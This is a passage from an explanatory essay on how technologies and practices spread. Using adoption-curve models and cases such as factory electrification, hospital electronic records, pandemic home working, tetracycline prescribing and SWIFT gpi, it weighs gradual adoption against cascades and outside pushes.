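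Suppose a machine's value to different firms follows a bell curve with a mean of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000, and its price starts at $160,000 and falls by $5,000 a year. Adoption reaches 10 percent after about 7 years and 90 percent after about 17. In general, the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes 2.56 · s/v years, where s is the standard deviation of the machine's value across firms and v is the yearly fall in price.

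If benefits vary less between firms, with a standard deviation of $5,000, and the price falls at the same steady pace, adoption stays below 10 percent for almost 11 years and then reaches 90 percent in another 2.6 years. No firm has copied another, so this sudden rise is not a cascade. It comes from the narrow spread of benefits, whereas a wide spread would make adoption gradual.

In this model, adoption stops when the price stops falling, whereas a cascade that has passed its critical mass would continue. If the price stops falling when 30 percent of firms have adopted, adoption stays at 30 percent. In practice the two can mix, because producers often cut costs as they learn from making more units. Each purchase then lowers the price for the next buyer, a feedback loop of the kind Arthur studied.

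Young also concedes that the falling-cost model predicts nothing by itself. It can fit any rising curve, given a suitable choice of benefits and costs, just as Slee objects that cascade theories can fit almost any history with a suitable choice of thresholds. To test the model, researchers need a measure of the benefits that does not come from the adoption curve. Griliches had corn yields and farm sizes, so his evidence is stronger than a good fit alone. Young has used Griliches's corn data to look for signs of which process was at work.

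### Electric motors in American factories

Some firms benefit from a technology more than others, which can explain why they start using it at different times. The electrification of American factories is the best-known case of a technology that spread slowly because using it well meant reorganising the work.

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed how factories moved to electricity, largely from the engineering journals of the time. In most nineteenth-century factories, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to them. If the engine or a main shaft broke down, a whole room or even the whole factory stopped.

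Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Owners usually put a large motor where the steam engine had been and left everything else in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. During the 1890s, some factories began to use "group drive", in which smaller motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 workshops. The last stage was "unit drive", with a separate motor on every machine. A few manufacturers used it before 1900, but it became the most common method only after the First World War.

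Devine's figures in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* put electric motors' share of the horsepower available for driving machinery at about 5 percent in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919, 78 percent in 1929 and 86 percent in 1939, more than half a century after the first factory motor. The curve is smooth but not logistic. On a logistic curve, the odds of adoption would grow by the same factor every decade, but here they rose 6.5-fold from 1899 to 1909 and only 1.7-fold from 1929 to 1939.

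Horsepower is an imperfect measure of how many machines ran on electricity. In group drive, one motor runs several machines and only has to meet their average load plus a safety margin. In unit drive, each machine has its own motor, which must handle that machine's maximum load, so unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity for the same equipment. A factory that switched from group to unit drive could therefore raise the electric share of horsepower without electrifying any more machines, and this may explain some of the share's growth in the 1920s.

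Manufacturers gained little by just swapping the engine for a motor. Fuel or purchased power usually made up between half a percent and 3 percent of production costs, so even a large saving on energy barely reduced the total. The important gains came from rearranging the factory. Without shafts overhead, managers could place machines in the order of the work, install cranes and enlarge one department without stopping the others. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

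The gains from unit drive were known by 1901, but it took another two decades to become common. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the delay largely to the cost of replacing plants that still worked. An owner had little reason to scrap a sound building full of shafts, while someone building a new factory could design it around motors.

But old equipment cannot be the whole explanation. If electric drive had been ready for everyone from the beginning and firms had only been waiting for their old plants to wear out, adoption would have been fastest at the start. Young proved that this holds no matter how much firms differ in how long they wait. The slow early growth must have had other causes, and Devine's history describes several. Most machine tools still came with pulleys for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers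 had adapted only 30 percent of their products for unit drive. Cheap power from electric utilities was not yet widely available. In 1909, 64 percent of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity generated on site, but by 1919, 57 percent ran on purchased power. Engineers also disagreed about the best layout, and in 1926 one at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many uses.

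Productivity rose far less gradually than the motors spread. According to David and Wright, manufacturing output grew by less than 1 percent a year relative to capital and labour for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. A firm could count as electrified for years before it reorganised, so adoption spread faster than the benefits.

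But slow reorganisation doesn't explain why so many firms gained those benefits in the same decade. David and Wright also point to cheaper power from utilities, good conditions for investment, and real wages 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier, after war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe. The delay supports the gradual view, but changes outside the factories contributed a good deal to the surge.

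The cost of reorganising should also affect how quickly other technologies spread. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that new ways of working with AI agents may spread faster than electrified production did, because firms can try them without rebuilding a plant.

### Lags between countries

Adoption dates differ much more between countries than they did between Iowa and Georgia. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, added more recent digital and energy technologies and found an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries.

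*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates when a technology reaches a country from how intensively the country then uses it. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018), a blog post about the same research, gives average lags of 130 years for mechanical spindles and 110 years for ships, both late-eighteenth-century innovations. Poor countries have since narrowed the gap in arrival dates but fallen further behind in intensity of use. By the 2022 working paper's estimates, developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

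The shape of the curve also depends on whether researchers count users or measure how much people use a technology. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that usage does not follow a logistic curve. The number of users has to level off by the time everyone has adopted the technology, but the number of phone calls or the amount of electricity used per person can keep growing.

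These lags show that adoption dates vary widely, but not why. A country may adopt late because the technology would not yet be profitable there, as the gradual view suggests, because a government kept it out, or because firms were waiting for one another. The averages are compatible with all three explanations, but they count against the idea that a useful technology normally spreads quickly around the world once a few countries have it.

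### Smooth totals and local jumps

Supporters of the cascade view can accept these curves but argue that they combine places that tipped at different times, as the Bell system's slow curve combined abrupt local conversions. If several thousand towns each pass their own critical mass and go from 10 to 90 percent use within a year, and the dates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of ten years, the national curve takes about 26 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

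Griliches's figures give this argument some support. His curve for Illinois takes 5.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, but in six of the nine districts he fitted there, the rise took between 3.7 and 4.5 years. The nine districts reached the 10 percent mark at different times between 1935 and 1939, so adding them together flattened the state curve. The contrast is greater in Missouri, where the rise took 7.7 years for the state but less than four for each of its three northern districts. Griliches noted that a sum of logistic curves is not usually logistic, although it comes close when the parts develop in similar ways.

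Even so, a rise over four growing seasons is a steep curve rather than a jump. Individual farmers in those districts did not switch all at once either, but converted their land in stages. Each district contains many separate communities, though, and some of them may have adopted in a sudden cascade. Only data on individual farms and on whom each farmer watched could show whether they did.

If local cascades did occur, they happened in different years. For corn, the timing depended in large part on when suitable seed arrived, and for factories, on the age of the plant and the supply of cheap power. A cascade could therefore explain how quickly each town changed, but the time the whole country took depended on the differences between towns.

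## The case that law, prices and crises cause the sudden changes

Towns with different soils and factories will usually adopt a technology in different years, but they can change together if one event affects them all. The event might be a legal deadline, a subsidy that halves a price, or an epidemic that closes most of a country's offices. In Weber's example of people on a street opening their umbrellas at the same time, it is the rain. Supporters of the third view accept that institutions sometimes change suddenly, but argue that an outside event causes the change.

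### A jump without influence

In the falling-cost model, adoption jumps if the price drops suddenly instead of steadily, even though firms don't influence each other. In the earlier example, the machine's value to different firms averages $100,000, with a standard deviation of $20,000. At a price of $130,000, 7 percent of firms have the machine. If the government then pays $30,000 towards each one, 50 percent will have it as soon as suppliers can deliver.

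When the machine cost $170,000, the same subsidy would have raised adoption only from nearly zero to 2 percent, because few firms value it at between $140,000 and $170,000. A modest subsidy can therefore have a large effect simply because many firms were close to buying. No purchase causes another, so the feedback gain is zero, although the result resembles a tipping point. Even where the curve is steepest, an extra $300 of subsidy adds only about 0.6 percentage points to adoption.

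A legal penalty works in a similar way. If c is the price and f is the fine for not having the machine, a firm buys when its own value v satisfies

v > c − f

If the machine costs $130,000 and the fine is $60,000, the 93 percent of firms that value the machine at more than $70,000 will buy it. If the law gives several years' notice, firms that would not otherwise want the machine gain nothing by buying early, so most will buy just before the deadline. But suppliers may not be able to serve them all at once. If installers can equip only 15 percent of firms a year, adoption will take almost six years to rise from 7 to 93 percent.

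When the subsidy or fine ends, firms keep the machines they have, but only 7 percent will replace them when they wear out. A subsidy or fine on its own therefore has no effect on adoption beyond the life of the equipment. The model also predicts no sudden rise in adoption among organisations not covered by the law or subsidy, which researchers can check if they find a suitable comparison group.

### Civil service reform in American cities

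In the nineteenth century, American mayors often gave city jobs to their political supporters. Civil service reformers wanted cities to hire by competitive examination and to protect employees from dismissal when another party won. Some states, including New York and Massachusetts, required their cities to adopt these procedures, but most let cities decide.

The sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker used this difference in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), which followed 167 cities from 1880 to 1935. Where the state required the reform, it spread rapidly and directly from the state to each city. Elsewhere it spread gradually over decades. The reform was much the same in both groups, so the contrast is good evidence that law can turn gradual adoption into rapid adoption.

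Tolbert and Zucker also asked which cities adopted civil service reform without a state requirement. At first, a city's characteristics helped predict whether it would adopt. Larger cities and those with many immigrants, for example, were more likely to reform early. Later, such characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early adopters were solving problems of their own, while later ones adopted because people had come to expect a proper city government to have a civil service.

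If they are right, social influence was strongest in the cities with the gradual curve, and the sudden change happened without it. But the fact that the predictors faded is weaker evidence than the difference in speed. Many of the cities with obvious reasons to reform had already done so, and the rest may have differed in ways the data did not record, such as the strength of a local party machine. The measured characteristics could then stop predicting reform even if no city was copying another.

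### Three pressures towards similarity

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell generalised the argument in the same year. In *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, a reprint of their 1983 article), they argue that the state and the professions have replaced market competition as the main force making organisations more bureaucratic. They describe three pressures that make organisations in the same field alike. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as a government or a large funder. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members bring the same training and standards to different employers.

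All three can act on one organisation. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* describes WNET, a New York public television station that relied on government funding when the Reagan administration cut it. The station had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. It was also in an uncertain industry where organisations copied competitors, hired each other's staff and took advice from consultants.

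Only coercive pressure clearly belongs to the outside-push view. Mimetic pressure is the copying that cascade theorists describe. Normative pressure could fit either view, since a professional body can change its standards for everyone on one day, or a practice can spread as employees change jobs. DiMaggio and Powell set out to explain why organisations become similar, which can happen quickly or slowly. But their theory suggests that sudden changes are most likely among organisations that depend on the same source of money, because a change in its terms affects them all at the same time.

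Managers interviewed years after they adopted a practice may credit efficiency even if legal pressure caused the change. In *Strength of a Weak State*, the sociologists Frank Dobbin and John Sutton studied the spread of company departments handling matters such as workplace safety and discrimination. The departments spread faster after new federal initiatives and appeared first in organisations exposed to government scrutiny. Middle managers soon began to describe them as cost-effective solutions to business problems rather than ways to comply with the law. This new justification might also help a department outlast the rule that created it.

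### Hospitals and electronic records

American hospitals depend heavily on money from the federal government, which pays for older patients through Medicare and shares the cost of poorer patients through Medicaid. In February 2009, Congress passed the HITECH Act as part of its response to the recession and used those programmes to reward hospitals for replacing paper charts with electronic health records. The payments began in 2011. Under Medicare, they started from a base of $2 million per hospital and increased with the number of patients it discharged. From late 2014, hospitals that failed to meet the government's standards lost a quarter of the annual increase in their Medicare rates, and two years later the penalty rose to three quarters.

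ASTP's *Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems among U.S. Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals* (2016), a report from the federal health technology office, gives the share of hospitals with at least a basic system each year. The share rose from 9.4 percent in 2008 to 15.6 percent in 2010, or about 3 percentage points a year. It then rose by 12 to 17 points in each of the next four years and reached 83.8 percent in 2015. Adoption sped up when the first payments began, two years after the law passed.

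Some acceleration is normal early in an S-curve, but a logistic curve through the 2008 and 2010 figures reaches only 44 percent by 2015, about 40 percentage points below the actual share. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, so the hospitals that the programme excluded are more informative. Between 2008 and 2015, adoption rose from 12 to 84 percent in general hospitals, but only from 7 to 15 percent in psychiatric hospitals, which could not claim the payments.

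Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha made this comparison systematically with 4,268 eligible hospitals and 851 ineligible ones. According to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, they used 2008 to 2010 as the period before the incentives. Adoption among eligible hospitals grew by 3.2 points a year in that period and 14.2 points a year afterwards, as University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports. Growth among ineligible hospitals also increased, from 0.1 to 3.3 points a year. If eligible hospitals would have sped up by the same amount without the payments, the effect of the programme was

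(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8 points a year

Over five years this comes to 39 points, a little more than half of the 71 points that eligible hospitals gained. Of the other 32, 16 came from growth at the old rate and 16 from the acceleration that both groups shared. The payments, about $21 billion in total, therefore seem to have turned a moderate rise into a steep one, though many hospitals would have adopted anyway.

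The estimate assumes that the ineligible hospitals show how the others would have adopted electronic records without the payments. The ineligible hospitals had barely started using these records before 2011, and the available systems may have suited them less. If so, the estimate overstates the effect of the payments. It understates the effect if the programme also helped ineligible hospitals, for instance by giving software companies a reason to improve their products. Even so, the gap between 15 and 84 percent is hard to explain without the payments.

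Hospitals adopted comprehensive systems more slowly than basic ones. A basic system needed ten functions, each working in at least one unit of the hospital. A comprehensive system needed more functions, all working in every unit, and only 40 percent of hospitals had one by 2015. Having the software also didn't mean using it. In 2011, 72 percent of hospitals already possessed certified software, which could mean only that they had a legal right to use it, but just 28 percent had a basic system running. Hospitals responded to the payments quickly, but they still had to do the reorganising that the gradual view emphasises.

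Evidence on doctors' offices seems to point the other way. Medical Xpress (2015) describes a study in which Stephen Mennemeyer and colleagues found that the payments had only a weak effect on doctors' use of electronic records. Their models attributed adoption largely to "imitation", which Mennemeyer explained as doctors copying their peers or responding to mandates. The imitation term in a model like Bass's also absorbs the effect of a mandate whose pressure grows with adoption, so the result is compatible with either contagion or an outside push. The hospital study is more useful for choosing between them because some of its hospitals were exempt.

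### The pandemic as a test of hysteresis

HITECH's payments lasted for years. To see how much adoption remains after outside pressure ends, researchers need pressure that starts suddenly and then stops, as the 2020 lockdowns did. Video consultations with doctors and tools for working at home had existed for years, but the pandemic forced millions of people to use them within weeks.

A widely used chart shows working from home rising from 4.7 percent of days in 2019 to 61.5 percent in May 2020. AEI, a Washington think tank, objects that the chart joins two different surveys. The earlier figure comes from a Census Bureau question about how people got to work in the previous week, so someone who stayed at home on Fridays would normally have answered "car" or "train". The later figure comes from an online survey that, in its first months, asked whether people were currently working at home, so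 it counted people instead of days. The true rise was probably smaller than the chart suggests.

*SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results from the same online survey, with about 26 percent of paid days worked from home in July 2026. The monthly series in *Work from Home Rate* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026) stayed between 24.5 and 27.3 percent from November 2025 to March 2026. Other surveys have given quite different figures, but most of the disagreement disappears when they use similar questions and populations, according to a paper by the same research group quoted by the blogger himaginary (2025) in *在宅勤務の測定*. That paper's preferred estimate for 2025 was a quarter of paid workdays.

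Home working has therefore kept about 38 percent of its rise:

(26 − 4.7) / (61.5 − 4.7) ≈ 0.38

If the true share of days worked from home in 2019 was 10 percent, then 31 percent of the increase has lasted. Either way, most of the increase disappeared, but a substantial part has lasted for years. Barrero and colleagues say the lasting part equals almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic rate.

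Telehealth followed a similar path. FAIR Health, a non-profit that collects American private insurance claims, found that remote care made up 0.15 percent of the services on those claims in April 2019 and 13 percent a year later. By 2023 it was about 5 percent, so telehealth had also kept a little over a third of its rise. But the payment rules that encouraged telehealth have mostly stayed in place. Before the pandemic, Medicare mostly paid for remote visits only when patients lived in rural areas and travelled to a clinic to make the call. The government lifted those limits in 2020, and Congress has repeatedly extended the looser rules, apart from a lapse of about six weeks during the government shutdown in autumn 2025. If doctors offer video visits because insurers now pay for them, the visits do not show hysteresis. Home working is a better test because no comparable rule keeps people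 at home.

A complete return to the old level would have suggested that the crisis had only forced people to do something they did not want, without carrying them past any critical mass. The partial return is harder to interpret, because people can keep a new habit without caring how many others do. Suppose a lockdown makes 60 percent of workers try working from home, and four in ten of them find that it suits both them and their employers. Then 24 percent of all workers will continue after the lockdown, even if each of them ignores everyone else. In this example, people learned from the crisis whether working from home was suitable, and the new level reflects the differences among them, as the gradual view would predict.

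In *Why Working from Home Will Stick* (2021), Barrero, Bloom and Davis gave several reasons to expect that the change would last. Working at home had gone better than people expected, and they had spent money on equipment and time on learning to use it. Home working also carried much less stigma than before. Only this last reason depends on what others do, because it is easier to be absent from an office when many colleagues are too. The survey's more recent results suggest that employers also help to determine how much people work from home. People who have worked from home since 2020 would like to do so about half a day more per week than they do now, and actual home working has been close to employers' plans since mid-2022.

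### When a push crosses a critical mass

Supporters of the cascade view can reply that an outside push and a critical mass often work together. In Granovetter's crowd, where people's thresholds for joining follow a bell curve, a temporary subsidy could bring in almost everyone. A historian would find the subsidy at the start of the rise and might credit it with the whole change, although most people joined because others had. The law or crisis would explain when the jump happened, and feedback between adopters would explain most of its size and why it lasted.

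This reply also fits a partial return. A threshold model can have an upper resting level well below 100 percent, because some jobs cannot be done at home however many other people work from home. If that level is 26 percent and the critical mass is, say, 15 percent, home working will fall from a lockdown peak of 60 percent to 26 percent and stay there. The path since 2020 looks the same as in the example where workers simply discovered what suited them.

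The two explanations differ in what a push in the opposite direction would do. Suppose a temporary return-to-office campaign cut home working to 10 percent of days. If there is a critical mass at 15 percent, home working should keep falling after the campaign ends, because the people still at home would be isolated. If people are following what they learned about their own jobs, home working should climb back towards 26 percent. The American data show no drop that large. Barrero and colleagues describe the pattern across education groups as stabilising since about 2023, though home working among people with graduate degrees slipped from 36.0 percent of days that year to 32.7 percent in the first part of 2026. That decline is too small and slow to suggest a collapse past a critical mass.

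Feedback among hospitals is plausible. Adler-Milstein, Furukawa and colleagues noted in *Early Results From the Hospital Electronic Health Record Incentive Programs* that electronic records bring much greater benefits when many hospitals have them and the systems are connected. Hospitals also kept their systems. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* reports that the share using electronic records was 87 percentage points higher in 2021 than in 2008, although the definition changed in 2014. But feedback need not be the reason they kept them, because the penalties remained and a hospital with computerised charts has little reason to return to paper even if its neighbours do.

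Psychiatric hospitals' low adoption is harder to reconcile with a critical mass. By 2015, more than four in five general hospitals had electronic records, but only 15 percent of the exempt psychiatric hospitals did. If adoption had been sustaining itself across the whole hospital system, many more of the exempt hospitals should have joined. Psychiatric hospitals may exchange few records with general ones, in which case general hospitals' adoption would matter little to them. Any critical mass that the payments helped to reach would then have been largely limited to the hospitals that received them.

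## Whether the shape of an adoption curve reveals its cause

Psychiatric hospitals could not claim the government's payments for electronic records, so researchers could compare them with hospitals that could. Most technologies spread without such a comparison group, and often the only record is the adoption curve. An S-curve alone is weak evidence of its cause, because contagion, thresholds and falling prices can all produce one. But S-curves that look alike can speed up and slow down in different ways. In 2009 Young published an analysis of which of these patterns contagion, thresholds and social learning can each produce. The results hold for a very wide range of mixes of eager and reluctant adopters, so if a curve rules out an explanation, assuming a different mix usually won't make it fit.

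### What contagion does not allow

Under contagion, growth depends on how often adopters meet non-adopters. When people mix at random, that frequency is proportional to A(1 − A), where A is the share of adopters. Young's test divides growth by this quantity:

H = (dA/dt) / [A · (1 − A)]

On a logistic curve, H is constant. In the Bass model, H equals q + p/A, where p is the rate of adoption without contact, q is the strength of existing users' influence, and A is the share who have adopted. H falls as adoption rises because contagion accounts for a growing share of new adoptions. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, H is 0.98 at 5 percent adoption and 0.44 at 50 percent.

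Differences between people make H fall further, because people with a high q tend to adopt first. Suppose half of a population has a q of 1 and the other half a q of 0.2, so the average is 0.6. By the time four in five of the first group have adopted, just over a quarter of the second have, and the average q among those still to adopt is about 0.37. Young proved that under contagion H must keep falling, whatever the mix of p and q, as long as some people adopt without contact. A(1 − A) also shrinks once adoption passes 50 percent, so adoption can't accelerate beyond that point.

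Suppose a technology's share in five successive years is 2, 4, 9, 22 and 50 percent. In the first year, H is 0.02/(0.02 × 0.98), or 1.02.

| Share at start of year | Share at end of year | H | Odds of adoption multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1.02 | 2.0 |
| 4% | 9% | 1.30 | 2.4 |
| 9% | 22% | 1.59 | 2.9 |
| 22% | 50% | 1.63 | 3.5 |

H rises every year, so contagion alone cannot have produced these figures. The last column supports the same conclusion without treating each year as a single step. Under contagion, the odds of adoption cannot grow by a larger factor in one year than in the year before, but in these figures that factor rises every year.

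Such differences are hard to see by eye. Young drew two S-curves that look very similar, one from the Bass model and one from the rule dA/dt = A^1.2 · (1 − A). Between 1 and 50 percent adoption, H falls from 1.00 to 0.76 on the Bass curve and rises from 0.40 to 0.87 on the other. Telling them apart takes accurate data, especially at the start. If the 2 percent in the example came from a survey of 500 people, it would represent ten adopters. If the survey had happened to find six, the first factor in the last column would be 3.4 instead of 2.0.

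### What thresholds and social learning allow

For thresholds, Young used a continuous version of Granovetter's rule, in which people act at a rate λ once enough others have adopted:

dA/dt = λ · [F(A) − A]

F(A) is again the share of people whose threshold is A or lower, and f(A) is the density of thresholds at A. The flow of new adopters grows at the relative rate λ[f(A) − 1], so it increases when adoption by another 1 percent of the population takes more than 1 percent of the population past their thresholds.

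If thresholds become more common as they rise from zero, as in the lower tail of a bell curve, this relative rate rises too. Adoption must then begin either by slowing down or by growing faster than exponentially, with the number of new adopters multiplying by a larger factor each period. In Granovetter's crowd with a standard deviation of 13, adoption first slows, as the share joining falls from 2.7 percent in the first round to 1.2 percent in the fourth. It later grows faster than exponentially, with 1.6, 2.2, 3.7, 7.8 and 21.6 percent joining in rounds six through ten.

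In Young's model of social learning, people respond to all the experience adopters have accumulated since the launch, rather than to the current number of adopters. Adoption always slows at first because the only early adopters are optimists who need no evidence, and fewer of them are left to adopt each month. Meanwhile, experience accumulates slowly with so few adopters. Once the evidence begins to persuade others, adoption can accelerate as sharply as it does in threshold models.

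The initial slowdown depends on Young's assumption that people adopt as soon as the expected benefit covers the cost. *Innovation adoption* (2024) instead models consumers who can wait for more information. In this model, when consumers are watching for bad news such as breakdowns, there can be a period when no one adopts. Some consumers then adopt, and later everyone adopts at the first opportunity if no breakdown has occurred. Social learning can therefore also produce a long wait followed by a rush.

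### Other processes that fit the same figures

The series from 2 to 50 percent is compatible with both thresholds and social learning, since any initial slowdown could have happened before adoption reached 2 percent. A falling price could also produce the series without any social influence. In the earlier example of a machine whose value to firms averages $100,000, with a standard deviation of $20,000, adoption will be 2, 4, 9, 22 and 50 percent if the price over the five years is about $141,000, $135,000, $127,000, $115,000 and $100,000.

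A falling H doesn't prove contagion either. If the price of the same machine drops by $5,000 every year, H falls from 0.49 at 10 percent adoption to 0.40 at 50 percent, even though no firm influences another.

Young's results also assume that everyone mixes at random in one large population. Suppose 60 percent of a country's farmers live in the east and 40 percent in the west, and the two groups never meet. If a new seed spreads through the east by contagion before it reaches the west, national adoption will pause near 60 percent and then accelerate again. This breaks the rule that adoption by contagion cannot accelerate beyond 50 percent, even though the seed spreads by contagion in both regions.

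Hybrid corn illustrates the method's limits with real data. Young's 2009 paper applies the method to Ryan and Gross's Iowa study, and an earlier version discusses Griliches's finding that adoption accelerated very strongly in its early phases. Social learning would normally slow adoption at first, but Young pointed out that it need not do so when evidence arrives in batches. Farmers get their evidence in annual batches because they plant once a year and see the results at harvest, so the early acceleration is consistent with social learning.

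Social learning can produce strong early acceleration, but so can thresholds or the arrival of better seed from outside. Young wrote that the patterns can make some explanations more plausible than others but are not enough to identify a single one. He considered the method useful mainly where researchers have no good data on individuals.

With such data, researchers can see who adopted after whom. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* uses information about adopters and their contacts to judge whether each person adopted spontaneously, after simple contact or under pressure from several contacts. Unlike most work on whole curves, it allows these processes to operate at once. In simulated populations, this information was generally enough to tell the processes apart, though accuracy varied. Distinguishing them is harder in real populations, because people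 who know each other may also see the same advertisements and have the same tastes.

### Doctors and tetracycline

The best-known evidence for contagion among professionals came from a study of doctors in four small Illinois cities. In *Medical Innovation* (1966), the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel followed the adoption of tetracycline, an antibiotic that the drug company Lederle launched in November 1953. They asked doctors to name the people they turned to for advice and discussion, and used prescription records to find when each doctor first prescribed the drug. For decades, researchers cited the results as proof that doctors adopt new drugs through their social networks.

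Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, doubted that doctors had needed their colleagues' reassurance. Tetracycline was chemically similar to two successful antibiotics already on sale. It had fewer side effects than the three existing broad-spectrum antibiotics and cost patients the same. Doctors could soon see whether it worked. Lederle also budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, and its sales representatives visited doctors' offices.

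Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalysed the records of 121 doctors over 17 months, 105 of whom had adopted by the end. They estimated how each doctor's chance of adopting in a given month depended on the doctor's characteristics and on how many of their contacts had already adopted. They measured contact in four ways, two based on direct ties and two on doctors with similar positions in the network. When they left advertising out of the model, contagion was statistically significant on all four measures. The odds of adoption were two to three times as high for doctors with the most exposure to adopters as for those with none.

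They then controlled for the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines, assuming that the effect of each page faded by a quarter every month. None of the four contagion effects remained significant, but Lederle's advertising had a strong effect. They estimated that the odds of adoption were about 3.5 times as high at the peak of Lederle's advertising as they would have been without it.

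But the advertising measure is the same for every doctor in a given month, so it can't explain why one doctor adopted before another. It also rose along with the number of adopters, so some of the effect attributed to advertising could have been doctors' influence on one another. The comparison within each month is more convincing. Doctors with more adopting contacts were not significantly more likely to adopt than others in the same month, and two earlier reanalyses had found the same.

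The doctors' own accounts leave some room for contagion. When asked how they had first heard of the drug, 52 percent named sales representatives and 10 percent named colleagues. When asked for their last source before adopting it, 28 percent named colleagues, more than any other source, and only 5 percent named sales representatives. Advertising may have made doctors aware of tetracycline, and colleagues may then have persuaded some of them. Van den Bulte and Lilien's reanalysis removes the evidence for contagion, but they conceded that their model, which treats awareness and persuasion as one step, could miss a weaker effect of this kind.

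Van den Bulte also co-wrote a later study of a new drug, *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar and colleagues, 2011), which found contagion among doctors even after controlling for marketing. The strength of this contagion depended on how heavily the earlier adopters prescribed the drug and on whether the doctors they might influence saw themselves as opinion leaders.

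### Friends who would have adopted anyway

Even where no company is advertising, friends may adopt one after another because they are alike. Sociologists call the tendency to associate with similar people homophily. Two friends who both love gadgets may buy the same phone a week apart without either influencing the other, and their purchases will look like contagion in the data.

Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) measured how often similarity between friends is mistaken for influence in a global instant-messaging network with 27.4 million users. They had daily records of who adopted a new mobile service, along with data on users' behaviour, demographics and location. They compared users who had adopting friends with users who closely resembled them but had no adopting friends. They found that earlier methods overestimated influence by 300 to 700 percent, and that similarity explained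 more than half of the apparent contagion.

Matching can account only for the similarities that researchers measure. Easley, Patacchini and Rojas (2020), in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, inferred people's preferences from what they had adopted before. Matching on these preferences reduced the estimated influence significantly more than matching on observable characteristics. Estimates of influence that leave out preferences may therefore still be too high.

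More data may not solve the problem completely. *Beyond Contagion* describes a result by Shalizi and Thomas, who identified situations in which researchers cannot tell contagion from hidden similarity between contacts by observation alone. Researchers then have to make assumptions about what causes what, or find a way to change some people's exposure and not others'.

### Banks and SWIFT gpi

Banks have a clearer reason than doctors to wait for one another, because a payment system is of little use to a bank until its partners join. SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, launched an upgrade called gpi on February 1, 2017. It offered same-day settlement and let banks track each payment to its destination. *Technology Adoption and Network Externalities in Financial Systems* (Kikuchi, 2026) studied 17 of the world's most important banks and concluded that five founding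 members had pushed gpi past a critical mass and set off a cascade.

In Kikuchi's model, adoption is gradual below the critical mass and much faster above it. The five founders joined on launch day, six more banks joined between day 31 and day 100, and the last six joined between day 100 and day 305. After launch day, banks therefore joined at a rate of about 1.8 per 30 days until day 100 and about 0.9 afterwards. Kikuchi notes that the pace declined but still describes the post-launch period as a cascade.

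Kikuchi places the critical mass at the entry of gpi's five founding banks. No bank could have joined earlier, so the data contain no period of slow adoption before the critical mass to compare with what followed. The five also coordinated their launch, so none was reacting to another's use of the live system. Kikuchi fitted an S-curve to the data and took the curve's slow start and rapid rise as support for the model, but 29 percent of the banks joined on the first day, so the slow start appears only in the fitted curve.

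The decline in pace does not rule out a cascade, since fewer banks were left to join. The share of the remaining banks that joined each day roughly doubled after day 100, from 0.6 to 1.2 percent. But every bank in the sample joined within 305 days. In a sample of only adopters, this share tends to rise towards the end whatever the cause, because the last few banks are certain to join.

Kikuchi's other evidence is that the banks most central to the network joined first. An "amplification factor" estimates how much adoption across the whole system would follow from a push at one bank. It averaged 11.8 among the founders and 7.8 among the rest, and the founders accounted for 39 percent of the total. But the factor is based on the banks' financial exposures and locations, not on observed responses to another bank's adoption. The data don't show that 39 percent was enough to start a cascade.

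Larger banks also joined earlier. When Kikuchi accounted for size, the estimated effect of the amplification factor halved, from about 16 days earlier per unit to 8, and was no longer statistically significant. Large banks may have joined earlier because they had more payments to speed up and more staff to install the system, as the gradual view would suggest. But 17 banks are too few to rule out a network effect.

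A more direct test would compare banks of similar size whose main partners had already joined with those whose partners had not. If the first group tended to join sooner, that would be evidence that banks had been waiting for one another. Researchers would still have to rule out that partners joined at similar times because they were alike, as many of the friends in Aral and colleagues' messaging network were.

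## Tests for a critical mass in experiments and field data

In an experiment, researchers can rule out similarity between friends as an explanation by assigning people to groups at random and setting the number of early adopters in each group. They can then test directly for a critical mass by varying that number across groups and checking whether the outcome jumps.

### Naming a face

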